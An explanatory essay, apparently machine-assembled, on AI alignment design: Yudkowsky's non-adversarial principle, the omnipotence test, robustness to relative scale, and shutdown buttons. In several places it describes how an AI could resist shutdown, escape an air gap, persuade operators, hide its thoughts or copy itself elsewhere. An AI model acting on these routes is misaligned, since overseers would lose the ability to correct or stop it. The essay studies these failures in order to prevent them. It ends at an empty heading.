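# The non-adversarial principle: designing an AGI that stays safe if one component becomes arbitrarily capable

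## What the non-adversarial principle says

The non-adversarial principle is a design rule for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can reason and plan across roughly the range of subjects that humans can, and perhaps far better than they do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set it out on Arbital, a wiki that carries much of his writing on AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that pursue what their designers intend). The rule, in Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, reads: "By design, the human operators and the AGI should never come into conflict." This means designers should never build a computation that tries to hurt people and then try to stop it.

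Yudkowsky objects to plans whose safety depends on containment, such as guards around the off-switch or a computer with no network connection. People naturally tend to think of such measures first when faced with a machine that might be dangerous, and he recommends some of them himself.

### Searches and components

The argument for the rule depends on viewing an AI as a collection of searches. A search goes through candidates and returns one that meets some criterion. A chess program searches over moves for one that leads to a win. In Yudkowsky's example, an AGI with the task of putting one strawberry on a plate searches over strategies for one that results in a strawberry on the plate. The criterion covers only the strawberry, and the candidates include every strategy the machine can represent, so the search may return a strategy that a person would not have had in mind.

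To say that an AI "wants" to reach the Internet, for example, is shorthand for saying that it runs a search in which reaching the Internet counts as success, or as a step towards success. A computation can therefore "try to hurt us" without malice and without harm being part of its criterion for success. A search for ways around a lock counts as trying to hurt us if people are worse off when it finds one.

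Different parts of a large AI system may run their own searches. A component here means a part of the system with its own job and its own level of skill, such as a planner that proposes actions, a grader that scores them, or a monitor that watches for trouble. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, describes such an agent as a physical system whose parts can work against each other. The kind of conflict Yudkowsky wants to avoid can therefore arise between a planner and the grader that checks it, as well as between the machine and its operators. To address how skilled a component may become before the design stops being safe, Yudkowsky uses his omnipotence test (would the AI still be safe if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome?), and the researcher Scott Garrabrant uses the idea of robustness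 to relative scale.

### Why not simply block the search?

Yudkowsky begins by arguing that designers are responsible for what an AGI does. Every memory access and every instruction follows from a program that people wrote, and if the program rewrites itself, the new code is still an effect of the old code. So when an AGI looks for a way out of its enclosure, its designers have built something that looks for a way out, and they could have built something else. Building both an AGI that tries to escape and an enclosure to stop it is like building a toaster with one element to heat the bread and a tiny refrigerator to cool it.

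Yudkowsky then argues that an engineer who relies on an air gap, keeping a computer physically disconnected from any network, is relying on a search for routes to the Internet to find nothing. To be sure of that, the engineer must have thought of every kind of route the search might consider. The AI might, for example, produce mobile-phone signals by modulating its own memory accesses, or talk its operators into letting it out. Yudkowsky adds that neither example is a real instance of the problem, because the worry is about routes that no human has already written down. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares this with computer security, where defenders face intelligent opponents who look for any flaw. With an AGI, the system looking for flaws may be more intelligent than the defenders. Even if an enclosure were perfectly sealed, its builders could hardly become confident that it was.

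His last step is that a search for escape wastes computing power even when it finds nothing. This makes more sense as a point about diagnosis than about cost, since the wasted electricity matters little. If the machine runs a computation that no designer would have asked for, then the design is producing computations that its designers do not understand, and finding nothing today is weak evidence that later searches will find nothing.

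The premise about responsibility is true, but the argument from unimagined options is stronger. Developers who train a neural network set in motion everything that happens inside it, yet they do not write the searches that training produces, and mostly they cannot read them. Calling a harmful search a design fault does not show how to avoid the fault or even notice it. The argument from unimagined options applies to trained systems as much as to hand-written ones, and it requires only a capable search and a large space of options. Blocking works when the space is small enough for a person to check every option.

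### Directing, limiting and opposing

If designers should not rely on blocking, they need an alternative. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three ways to get good outcomes from an AGI, and Internet access illustrates all three.

Directing means making the AI want the right thing. A successfully directed AI with full Internet access does beneficial things with it, because its goals are good and it understands well enough which actions have good results. Limiting means keeping the AI from thinking or acting in domains where it is not aligned. If somebody plugs an Internet feed into a limited AI, it does nothing with the feed, because its programmers have not put the Internet on the whitelist, the list of domains in which it may think. Opposing means blocking the AI from succeeding at the wrong thing. For example, the programmers disconnect the machine from the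 Internet and put its processors in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, hoping that an AI that wants to reach the Internet will be unable to.

In the language of searches, a directed AI runs searches whose success nobody minds. A limited AI does not run the search at all. Only opposing leaves a harmful search running and bets on its failure, and that is why the non-adversarial principle accepts directing and limiting as main plans and refuses opposing that role. Limiting deserves more attention than it might seem to at first, because it does not require anyone to have solved the whole problem of giving a machine good values. Designers can align the AI in one domain and keep it out of the rest until they have done more work. (Yudkowsky allows for a fourth category, stabilizing, which covers ordinary reliability such as code without memory leaks.)

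Yudkowsky would still build the air gap, just as engineers build a concrete containment shell around a nuclear reactor in case the core melts down. They don't plan for a meltdown to happen just because they expect the shell to hold. In *Niceness is the first line of defense*, he says designers should first think as though boxes and air gaps did not exist, so that these do not distract them from conceiving an AGI that will not want to hurt anyone however much power it has. They should then add the backstops in case that first line of defence fails.

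How a team would react to an attempted escape is a practical sign of whether it has kept to this order. Yudkowsky argues that the team should be astonished, then look for whichever strong-seeming assumption has turned out false. A team that logs the attempt, notes that the cage held and carries on has come to rely on the cage, whatever its documents say. The principle therefore concerns what a safety argument relies on. Two laboratories could own identical Faraday cages and only one of them follow the principle, so an inventory of safety equipment cannot show whether a developer complies.

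The same thinking applies to the safety measures themselves, since each can create a conflict where there was none. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, Yudkowsky considers an AI that its designers want to keep in a box. He thinks they should first work out how to build an agent that cares only about things inside the box and has no motive to affect anything outside, before they think about Faraday cages and concrete. A further step would be to build an agent that wants to be in the box and climbs back in if something goes wrong. Yudkowsky is wary of this, because such an agent might build a superintelligence outside the box to make sure it stays inside. For practical purposes, he would settle for an AI that leaves the safety measures alone. He makes an exception for measures that are part of the AI's own code, if the AI can rewrite that code. An AI indifferent to such a measure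 would tend to leave it out of the next version, so it needs at least some positive motive to keep it.

### The 2001 version of the idea

The attitude behind the principle is older than its formulation in terms of searches. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a treatise of nearly book length on how to build a benevolent machine, has a section titled "Beyond the Adversarial Attitude". In it, Yudkowsky criticizes the habit of treating an AI like a person who might rebel. In familiar stories, a djinn grants the letter of a wish but spoils its spirit out of resentment, or a golem digs a ditch ten miles long because it does not understand when to stop. Yudkowsky argues that such stories, and Hollywood's versions of them, have trained people to worry about the wrong things. Resentment is a product of human evolution, and a machine will not have it unless somebody puts it there. Yudkowsky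 writes that "if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost", yet designers with the adversarial attitude keep adding safeguards against events that could occur only long after the AI had started to go wrong.

He instead proposes "unity of will", in which the AI generates for itself the wishes that an idealized altruistic human would have. The AI still has safeguards, but it consents to them. He reasons that a young AI is untested, and that a programming error or a bit flipped by radiation could corrupt its goals. A Friendly AI would recommend safeguards for another AI in that condition, and since it has no evolved bias in its own favour, it should recommend them for itself too.

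Yudkowsky applies the principle to concealment. Programmers correct an AI by observing it, comparing its idea of Friendliness with their own, and repairing the difference. An AI that hid its thoughts would break that process. A future version of the AI might come to believe that hiding its thoughts is justified, and it might be right if the programmers were about to make a bad change. Yudkowsky argues that a malfunction in the AI is both the more probable explanation and the more disastrous one, so the present AI has reason to help block all concealment by its future version, even if that version considers it justified. One way is to write a readable record of the AI's thoughts to storage it cannot alter, which he calls a "poor man's flight recorder".

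The book already contains much of the later principle. It relies first on what the AI wants and only second on safeguards, which the AI should not object to. It also advises designers to overestimate the AI's power rather than underestimate it. An AI that remains Friendly when it commands advanced nanotechnology will probably remain Friendly when it controls traffic lights, but perhaps not the other way round. The book also rules out solutions that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, which is close to the omnipotence test.

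The grounds are different, however. The section argues from the mistake of reading human psychology into machines, while the later page argues from searches that may cover options nobody imagined. The section treats the AI as a single will and does not consider one component outgrowing the others. It is also much more hopeful about the AI's pursuit of power. Elsewhere in the book, Yudkowsky observes that power is usually a useful subgoal for a Friendly AI, as it is for almost anyone with a goal. He expects the shared goal to keep this safe, because a Friendly AI would itself want a safeguard that hampers it slightly but would hamper an unfriendly AI greatly. That works only for an AI whose goals are already nearly right, and he concedes that an AI Friendly enough to obey an injunction against concealment is just as likely not to need one. In a later essay, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he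 harshly criticized his thinking from this period, describing an "Eliezer2001" who met each challenge by finding new reasons for an unchanged plan. The book is best read as evidence of where the principle came from.

### The searches inside other searches

By the time of the Arbital pages, the usefulness of power and survival had become the main obstacle. A search for ways to avoid being shut down comes by default with searches that people do want, so nobody needs to write it.

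Suppose an agent's task is to fetch coffee, and it searches for plans that end with the coffee delivered. A plan in which someone switches the agent off halfway ends without coffee, so plans in which nobody does so score higher, and a sufficiently capable search will look for ways to prevent anyone from switching the agent off. The agent only has to recognize that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead"; it doesn't need an instinct for self-preservation. The same reasoning applies to other goals. The tendency of very different goals to make the same intermediate steps useful is called instrumental convergence, and it means that a harmless task can contain a sub-search that the non-adversarial principle forbids.

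Adding a penalty for unwanted behaviour to whatever the AI maximizes is an obvious remedy that tends to fail, as Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains. Let Uᵢ be the AI's utility function in round i, the function that scores its options, and let Xᵢ be the highest-scoring option it can find. The programmers dislike Xᵢ, so they write a penalty Pᵢ that takes 100 points off everything they classify as the same mistake. The new utility function is Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ, and the AI settles on a new best option, Xᵢ*, which looks acceptable. Then the AI becomes more capable and can consider options it could not conceive of before. One of these is Xᵢ₊₁, which closely resembles Xᵢ but lies just outside the boundary of Pᵢ. The two are similar because whatever made Xᵢ score well is still part of the function. As the forum post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out, the forbidden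 behaviour was probably a high-value one before the penalty was added.

Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. With more computing power it discovers heroin, and the programmers penalize giving people heroin. It switches to cocaine, and when the programmers penalize all known drugs, it starts researching a new one. The programmers then penalize forcing any drug on people. The AI considers building a separate machine to do it, then paying humans to do it, then advertising to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily, and the programmers block each plan. All seems well until the AI is capable enough to prevent further edits and notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates. Yudkowsky grants that the story might end harmlessly if the AI kept checking new plans with its users and letting them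 edit it, but he would not want to rely on that.

The story is invented, and the problem it illustrates depends on three conditions that Yudkowsky states. The AI must choose actions by their consequences, or run some other search in which an option similar to the blocked one can meet the same criterion. The domain must have too many similar options for anyone to list. And the AI must lack an exact specification of what people value in that domain. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a programmer can forbid the centre square and be certain that no other square is equivalent to it. For real-world evidence, Yudkowsky points to people and firms who expect no penalty for breaking the spirit of a law. When a profitable practice becomes illegal, they often switch to the closest practice that the law's wording still allows.

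Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that he agreed with most of this but drew a different lesson. He thought a system that maximizes an explicit goal minus some improvised penalties was doomed for many reasons, and he expected sensible developers to be working on other designs. He saw the problem as evidence against one approach to building AI, which other approaches may not share. Yudkowsky thought they disagreed about whether the advanced systems that matter will choose actions by their consequences, or maximize anything over a rich space of options. He thought they would, and he expected the same of "approval agents", Christiano's alternative in which the AI takes whatever action its overseer would rate most highly, once somebody specified their architecture. Neither of them had such a system to examine, and how practical the principle is depends a good deal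 on which of them is right.

Yudkowsky suggests limiting the AI to strategies that people have approved, instead of allowing everything they have not yet forbidden. This also restricts what the AI can do, and it raises a further problem with the AI's own shutdown. An AI that never thought about its off-switch would have no plans concerning it, but the off-switch is part of the world, so a general search for the best explanation of the AI's observations will tend to produce a model that includes it. Nobody yet knows how to divide the world into domains cleanly enough to prevent this. Arbital therefore describes how to implement the principle as "a major open problem". Designers may need finer control over which computations give rise to which others than they get from the default instruction, "Search for any action in any domain which achieves X."

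## How much to demand: one component, every component or a stated gap

To check a design against the non-adversarial principle, designers have to imagine that a search inside it succeeds and then ask who would get hurt. They must first decide how much success to imagine, because a planner slightly better than expected will find a few surprising plans, while one with no limits will find all of them. They must also decide whether to imagine the whole system improving at once or only one component, since a design can be safe in one case and dangerous in the other.

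### The omnipotence test

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, asks whether running an AI's code would lead to something bad if the AI suddenly knew every fact and could choose any outcome directly. A design passes if the AI would stay aligned, at least cause no catastrophe, or fail safely, for example by pausing to ask its users a question. If designers can predict that the AI might act destructively with unlimited power, Yudkowsky wants them to treat this as a bug, even if they never expect the AI to have such power. He applies this policy only to agents meant to act in the real world, with all its options.

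He compares the situation to NASA engineers who discover that an alignment of four planets would crash their code and make a rocket's engines explode. Even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years, they would conclude that the program has a major bug, since a correct program wouldn't blow up the rocket however the planets were arranged. The alignment shows that the code handles some general case wrongly, and the same fault could appear under other conditions that nobody thought to try.

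A safety argument for an AI is suspect where it assumes that "the AI will not find out that..." or "the AI will not be able to...". Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can become very confident of such assumptions, because it is hard to put an upper limit on an advanced agent's power or a lower limit on the time it needs to react. He therefore wants nothing important to depend on them.

One of his examples is a pause button. Programmers watch the AI for unexpected gains in power and press the button if they see one. This works only if every gain is slow enough for a person to notice and respond. The programmers may have good evidence for that, perhaps because the AI has never gained much power in a day, but their design still depends on it. Yudkowsky would have the AI pause itself whenever it acquires a capability that the programmers have not yet approved, so that the speed of the gain doesn't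 matter.

Limiting the AI to approved plans helps for the same reason. A sudden jump in power gives the AI many new options, but it takes none of them until its users approve them.

Yudkowsky concedes that perhaps no AGI could use sudden unlimited power well, or even safely. The system can still pass the test by detecting that something strange has happened, saving its state to disk and stopping. This makes the test easier to pass than its name suggests, because designers don't have to work out what a benevolent omnipotent machine would do if theirs reliably stops.

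The NASA comparison is open to question, though, because four planets may really line up one day but no machine will ever be omnipotent. A bridge that would collapse under an infinite load doesn't have a bug, and its engineers are right to work out the largest load it will carry and add a margin. One could argue that an AI should be treated the same way. The best answer is that nothing in a bridge is looking for the load that will break it, whereas on Yudkowsky's account, an AI that would hurt people as soon as it found a way is already looking for one, and extra power only lets it succeed. When this is true of a design, failing the test reveals a fault that exists today. But if an AI would do harm at unlimited power for a reason unrelated to anything it does now, its designers learn much less from the failure.

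Yudkowsky still allows designers to estimate what an AI can do. They need these estimates to plan the backstops, which only have to contain a realistically powerful agent that cannot break the laws of physics.

### Limits on what any machine can know

Physics also provides an objection to imagining omniscience in the first place. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos theory to argue that some predictions are impossible for any machine, however intelligent. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties about the present grow exponentially. If an initial error ε doubles every T days, it reaches a size Δ after T × log₂(Δ/ε) days. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely therefore adds only about ten doubling times to the forecast. Weather simulations are useful for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based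 on the local historical climate. Better instruments cannot remove all the uncertainty, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some at the atomic scale, and chaos can amplify it.

Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too. If so, a superintelligence might find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person.

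Several readers of their essay replied that getting one's way does not require predicting everything. People cope with the weather by preparing for whatever comes, and an expert pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. A capable planner would likewise prefer plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. One reader added that a machine could far surpass people without being omniscient. For example, a machine that could imitate ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, working together at a hundred times human speed, would be far beyond any human organization. Another reader observed that people of ordinary intelligence already manipulate one another easily.

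These replies seem right, but the objection does reveal a weakness in the omnipotence test. Suppose a laboratory inspects its AI at times drawn from a physical noise source. No machine can predict those times, so a safety argument may reasonably assume that this one can't. An omniscient AI would know them anyway, so a design that relies on surprise inspections could fail the test because of an assumption that is true. But the assumption is narrow, since chaos limits what the AI can predict and safety arguments usually need a limit on what it can bring about. An AI that cannot predict an inspection may still be able to persuade the inspector, tamper with the noise source, or leave nothing for an inspector to find.

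### Scaling up, scaling down and relative scale

The omnipotence test concerns one extreme level of capability. In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) wants a proposal for a safe AI to keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when capabilities change more generally. He distinguishes three kinds of change.

Robustness to scaling up means that safety does not depend on the AI being too weak to cause trouble. Designers can check for it by supposing that the AI actually maximizes whatever it is optimizing. Some designs fail because their designers expect the AI to do a task in a particular way, and a smarter AI finds a disastrous way they did not foresee. Others fail because they rely on a welcome side effect. Suppose a publisher rewards an AI for selling newspapers and forbids every trick that comes to mind, so that good reporting is the best remaining way to sell them. A more capable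 AI will find a trick the publisher missed, and the good reporting will stop.

Robustness to scaling down means that safety does not depend on the AI being powerful enough. Garrabrant describes a system that predicts what people would approve of and acts only on that. It does what people want if its predictions are perfect, but if they aren't, errors can multiply when the system stacks many predicted people together, until it pursues what looks like a random goal. For example, if each prediction is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 100 predictions is entirely right only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Garrabrant accepts that designers can't really make a system work at every lower level of skill, but they may be able to make it fail gracefully.

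Christiano was less worried about scaling down. In the discussion under Garrabrant's post, he wrote that designers have little to fear if they can verify by experiment that a component is well above the level at which the system would fail. Conjecture's *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022) applies the idea differently, to check claims that solving one problem would solve alignment. If researchers could read everything an AI thinks, for instance, they could catch each problem before it did any damage. That argument requires complete success, because researchers using a method that was merely very good might miss exactly the thoughts that mattered.

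A design could therefore pass the omnipotence test and still be dangerous at every capability level anyone will ever build.

Robustness to relative scale means that safety does not depend on an AI's subsystems being similarly powerful. Garrabrant thinks this is easiest to see when subsystems oppose each other. If one part of an AI suggests plans and another checks them for problems, making the first much more capable may lead it to plans that exploit the second's weaknesses.

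Subsystems can work against each other even if nobody designed them to. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) illustrates this with a deliberately crude agent. The agent's epistemic subsystem forms beliefs and aims only at accuracy. Its instrumental subsystem chooses actions and uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the instrumental subsystem becomes too capable relative to the epistemic one, it may make the beliefs more favourable as a way to "do well". This conflict arises because the epistemic subsystem's output serves as the instrumental subsystem's score. A gap in the other direction might also lead to bad results.

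Garrabrant thinks robustness is very hard to achieve, and he allows that people may have to rely on systems that aren't robust in all these ways and take care not to push them too far. He asks that they at least realize they are doing so. Proposals that aren't strongly robust to scale still worry him, because he suspects that AI is very early on a logistic curve, which starts slowly and becomes steep before levelling off, and so he expects large differences in capability to appear quickly.

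### Three versions of the demand

A designer who wants robustness to relative scale still has to decide how large a gap the system should withstand. This section introduces some notation and the names "strong", "bounded" and "fail-safe" to make the options easier to compare. Neither Garrabrant nor Yudkowsky uses them.

Suppose a system has n components with capabilities k₁, k₂, ..., kₙ, which measure how well each component does its own job. The list (k₁, ..., kₙ) describes the system at a given moment, and ∞ means that a component succeeds perfectly at whatever it searches for. A list is safe if a system with those capabilities causes no catastrophe, and an orderly shutdown counts as safe. The gap G is the largest number in the list minus the smallest. If the omnipotence test supposes that all components become unlimited together, a design passes when (∞, ..., ∞) is safe.

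The strong version requires the system to stay safe however far one component outgrows the rest. For each component i, the system must remain safe when kᵢ rises to any level, including ∞, and the other levels stay the same. For a system at (k₁, k₂), this means (x, k₂) is safe for every x above k₁, and (k₁, y) is safe for every y above k₂.

Under the bounded version, designers state a number g, and the system must stay safe as one component grows, but only while the gap G is less than g. They must also give some reason to expect the real gap to stay below g.

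The fail-safe version covers gaps that reach g. Before the component that has grown too far causes harm, the system must detect the gap and then either limit that component or shut down in an orderly way.

Any design that meets the strong version also meets the bounded version, whatever g may be. A fail-safe design with a perfectly reliable detector meets the strong version as well, since an orderly shutdown counts as safe. But the detector is itself a component and has its own place in the list. It must keep working while the component it watches becomes unlimited, and if that component gains something by fooling it, the designers have the old problem again in a new place. The fail-safe version is therefore an improvement only if noticing a gap is much easier than surviving one. (Proposals for such mechanisms range from limits on a planner's search to a pause after each gain in capability.)

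The bounded version has its own difficulty, because G only makes sense if all the components can be measured on one scale. Chess ratings work because all the players play the same game, but a planner and a monitor do different jobs. The natural way to compare them is to run them against each other and count how often the monitor catches what the planner tries. The direction of the gap also matters, since a checker far better than the proposer is usually welcome, while in MIRI's crude agent a large gap in either direction could be harmful. Designers may therefore need a separate limit on how far each component can exceed each of the others. A system with n components would then need n(n − 1) limits, or twelve for four components.

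### Why one test cannot stand in for another

Two simple designs show that an AGI can pass the omnipotence test without meeting the strong version, and vice versa.

Take a proposer that searches for the plan a checker will rate most highly, and a checker that searches for flaws. Suppose a checker of skill c spots every flaw up to difficulty c, and a proposer of skill p can devise plans with flaws up to difficulty p. A plan with a hidden flaw can appear to offer more than any sound plan, because its benefits don't have to be real. So when p is greater than c, the highest-rated plan may be one with a flaw that the checker cannot see. The system is unsafe at (∞, c) for any finite c. At (∞, ∞), the checker finds every flaw and the proposer gains nothing from hiding one. This design passes the omnipotence test and fails the strong version. (It passes only if the checker is looking for the right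 kind of flaw, and if a plan can do nothing to the world, or to the checker, before it gets approval.)

A design can meet the strong version and still fail the omnipotence test. Suppose a planner searches for the most effective way to reach a carelessly stated goal, and an executor carries out the planner's instructions exactly and does nothing else. At present, the planner knows only a dozen recipes, and the executor is a robot arm bolted to a kitchen bench that couldn't seriously hurt anyone, however it moved. If only the planner becomes unlimited, it may find a catastrophic plan, but the arm can't carry it out. If only the executor becomes unlimited, it could do anything, but the planner only gives it cooking instructions. If both become unlimited, the planner finds the catastrophic plan and the executor carries it out.

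| Design | Present capabilities | Only the first component unlimited | Only the second component unlimited | Both unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer and checker | Safe if p ≤ c | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Planner and executor | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |

The kitchen example works only if nothing the arm can do is dangerous and nobody reads the plans and acts on them. If the arm could type messages to people, an unlimited planner might do great harm through it. Somebody has to check the arm's possible movements, which is feasible only because there are so few.

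With more components, neither test covers many of the possible cases. Any group of components might become unlimited while the others stay as they are, and n components form 2ⁿ − 1 such groups. A system of ten components has 1,023 cases, of which the strong version covers ten and the omnipotence test covers one. Garrabrant's own definition is broader than the strong version, since he does not want safety to depend on any subsystems being similarly powerful. Few designers could work through a thousand cases, so they have to ask which components share a cause of growth. Two components that run on the same neural network will probably improve together, so it makes sense to imagine that case.

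### Will large gaps arise?

Christiano put the question of unequal components to Yudkowsky in the discussion under Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*. (Surviving copies omit the names of the commenters. A later comment refers to the questioner as Paul, and the answers appear to be Yudkowsky's, since they defend his proposal against Paul's question.)

Christiano asked Yudkowsky to consider an AI made of many interacting subsystems, or a world containing many AI systems, and asked whether he wanted safety even if one of them became omniscient and the others did not. Christiano thought this would be a nice property but a pretty ambitious one, and he wasn't convinced that it mattered much. He did not expect massive disparities in power to arise during normal operation without the AI systems that would be designing new AI systems noticing them. Whether it is useful to design for such disparities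 therefore seemed to him to depend on how plausible they are, which is an empirical question.

Christiano also expected critics to ask why, if a design fails at a large enough gap, anyone should think the real gap is small enough. He did not find this compelling in cases where designers can say "relatively precisely" what kind of gap is small enough.

Yudkowsky answered that he did want safety in that case. If a system behaves unsafely when subsystem A becomes too much smarter than subsystem B, its designers should have built it to detect that A is getting too far ahead, and then to limit A, suspend to disk or otherwise fail safely. He complained that Christiano often seemed sure that some larger solution would solve whole classes of problems. He asked him to state the background assumption and explain how an AI that behaves badly when A is overpowered would still be safe. Another commenter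 pointed out that Christiano had said the scenario was unlikely, not that it was safe.

Of the three versions, Christiano was defending the bounded one. Yudkowsky said yes to the strong one, but the remedy he described is the fail-safe one, so the two men are closer than their tone suggests. An engineer building Yudkowsky's detector has to decide how large a gap should trigger it, and so needs the fairly precise statement that Christiano thought possible. Christiano also relied on a large gap being noticed, but he left that to whatever AI systems were doing the design work, while Yudkowsky wanted detection built into the system that might fail. Yudkowsky's position is stronger because noticing a gap does not close it. Christiano's forecast could be correct and the system could still do harm if nobody had arranged a response to the gap.

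The exchange reflected a more general disagreement about small faults. Yudkowsky (2015) tried to describe it in a comment, warning that his account of Christiano's view might be wrong or a strawman. He thought building a smarter-than-human AI was at least as hard as building a space shuttle in a place where the wrong temperature on one O-ring, a rubber seal, makes the whole craft blow up. He thought Christiano did not quite share his sense that enough minor-seeming structural problems add up to "automatic death".

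An example in the same comment applies to the bounded version. Christiano had suggested that an AI which works well with a person giving it instructions could work with very little human involvement, if it could predict what the person would say. Yudkowsky imagined something important that the person would say at least once in every 100 rounds. In any single round, silence is the most likely prediction and a reasonable one. But an AI that predicts silence 100 times in a row has left out the important remark, and the result could be catastrophic. He expected Christiano to reply that after 99 silent rounds the remark becomes very probable, so leaving it out of the last round would be a large and obvious error. Yudkowsky thought that an AI with only partial coverage might make that error anyway. There might also be no last round, only a gradual decline over a million simulated rounds. A predictor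 can therefore stay reasonably close to the person at every step and still go badly wrong over the whole run, so designers who state a tolerable gap also have to state how long the system can run with it.

In the discussion under Garrabrant's post, Christiano was ambivalent about relative scale, because designers can often have strong empirical evidence and fairly good theoretical reasons for their assumptions about relative capabilities. His own scheme probably needed only the assumption that a model does not improve much from one training update to the next. The commenter adamShimi later doubted that relative scale is as fundamental as scaling up and scaling down. He saw no general reason to expect components to differ much in power, especially when designers train them by the same approach, but he agreed that some proposals might depend on their staying close.

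One objection, from an earlier comment, is that if developers train both sides of an asymmetric game, in which each side has a different task, one side may improve faster than the other. For example, a single neural network might learn both to write programs with hidden faults and to find such faults. Even with identical training methods, it may not become equally good at both, since one task may be harder. Christiano agreed that asymmetric games are the interesting case, and that designers can rarely get by with an assumption as weak as his. A commenter who drew on the study of complex systems added that properties which seem to hold at every scale usually hold only across some orders of magnitude.

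Evidence about relative capabilities is therefore reliable within the range where somebody has measured them. If developers raise capabilities in small steps and compare the components after each one, they can reasonably rely on the bounded version, and Christiano is right that the strong version may then require more than they need. (The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has also objected that the demand is excessive.) If capabilities can jump between measurements, the evidence is out of date when developers need it most. Garrabrant expects large differences to appear quickly, while Christiano expected that any large differences would be noticed. The choice between the versions depends largely on which forecast one accepts.

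### The check, step by step

A designer can apply the strong version to a particular system as follows.

1. List the components. Include any people whose judgement the system relies on, since their abilities will stay roughly the same while the machine's grow.
2. Say what each component searches for. This means the criterion that counts as success in the code or in training, which may differ from the purpose the designers had in mind. For a trained neural network, the training criterion is only a first guess, because the network may have learned to search for something else.
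3. Suppose that each component in turn succeeds perfectly while the others stay as they are.
4. Trace the harm. Follow the component's output to whatever uses it, and ask whether the criterion can be met in a way that leaves people worse off.
5. Name the repair. If there isn't one, name the assumption that remains, including the size of the gap it allows and the evidence for it.

A hypothetical system that orders stock for a shop has three components. A forecaster searches for predictions of next month's sales that will match the sales figures, a buyer searches for orders that will bring the highest recorded profit, and an auditor searches for orders that break the shop's rules.

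The forecaster needs checking too, even though it looks harmless. Suppose it searches over everything its predictions can cause, and succeeds perfectly. It could predict that the shop will sell nothing. The buyer would then order nothing, the shelves would stay empty and the prediction would come true, which would meet the criterion exactly but ruin the shop. One repair is to train the forecaster only on predictions that the buyer never sees, so that training doesn't reward it for influencing the orders.

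A perfect buyer finds the orders that bring the highest recorded profit, which may include orders that exploit an accounting error or commit a kind of fraud the auditor doesn't recognize. The designers could restrict the buyer to a whitelist of suppliers and order types. If the shop needs the buyer to have more freedom than that, the design still depends on the auditor recognizing any trick the buyer can devise. The designers would then have to say how much better the buyer could become before the auditor missed a trick, and how they know.

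A perfect auditor finds every violation. If the rules are so strict that every order breaks one, the shop stops ordering. This costs money but gives the owner time to change the rules.

The designers should then repeat the exercise with all three components unlimited, because the kitchen robot example showed that checking them one at a time can miss a danger. With an unlimited auditor, the buyer can no longer get away with breaking a rule, but it can still do anything the rules don't forbid. While looking for profit, it may well find something that the shop's owner never thought to prohibit.

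## An off-switch and an air gap

Yudkowsky's own examples, the air gap and the shutdown button, are simple enough to check in full. The air gap clearly fails the check. The shutdown button takes longer to assess because researchers have proposed several ways to make an AI content to have one, and each depends on a different assumption.

### The air gap

An air-gapped system has three components: the AI's planner, the gap, and the people who work on the machine. Only the planner searches for anything. The gap is a missing cable, so it will not become more effective over time. The people may become more careful, but only up to a limit.

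If the planner succeeds perfectly while the air gap and the people stay as they are, it finds any existing route to the Internet, through the hardware or the people. As Yudkowsky argued, safety then depends on the planner's search finding no route.

A search can find a channel that nobody meant to provide, as happened in a real experiment described in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection, to design an oscillator (a circuit that produces a regular signal). One solution used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby personal computers. The circuit only received signals, so this was not an escape, but the algorithm found the channel without any concept of radio.

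The bounded version doesn't help much here, because designers would have to state how capable the planner can become before it finds a route, and they can't estimate how hard it is to find a route they haven't thought of. Arbital recommends fixing this by limiting the AI, so that if it gets Internet access "on some random Tuesday", it does not want to use it until its programmers take some step to allow it. This still assumes that the limit holds.

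### What the AI has to want

A shutdown button needs more cooperation than an air gap does, because it starts an orderly procedure in which the AI suspends itself to disk. If designers build one, Arbital lists four conditions that they must also ensure:

1. The AI wants there to be a shutdown button.
2. The AI wants the state of the button to reflect what its operators decide, including when they change their minds.
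3. The AI does not want to influence the operators to press the button or to leave it alone.
4. The AI does not want anything except an orderly suspension to disk to follow a press.

Leaving out any of these gives the AI a way round the button. An AI that wanted a button to exist but didn't care whether it reflected the operators' decisions could leave it in place and cut the wire. If it also cared about reflecting their decisions, it might still persuade them not to press the button. An AI that didn't want to influence them might arrange for a copy of itself to start elsewhere after the press.

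The alternative is an AI that does not think about the button at all, for instance because the button is outside the domains it may think about. This limits the AI, whereas the four conditions describe directing it. Arbital also allows for a big red lever that cuts the electricity if the AI fails to suspend itself, but only as a fallback.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, explains why an off-switch cannot be the main plan. He imagines someone holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of trouble. The AI then has to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before it misbehaves, which would be only a slight extra difficulty for an extremely intelligent AI. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it would have no reason to prevent it.

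### Utility indifference

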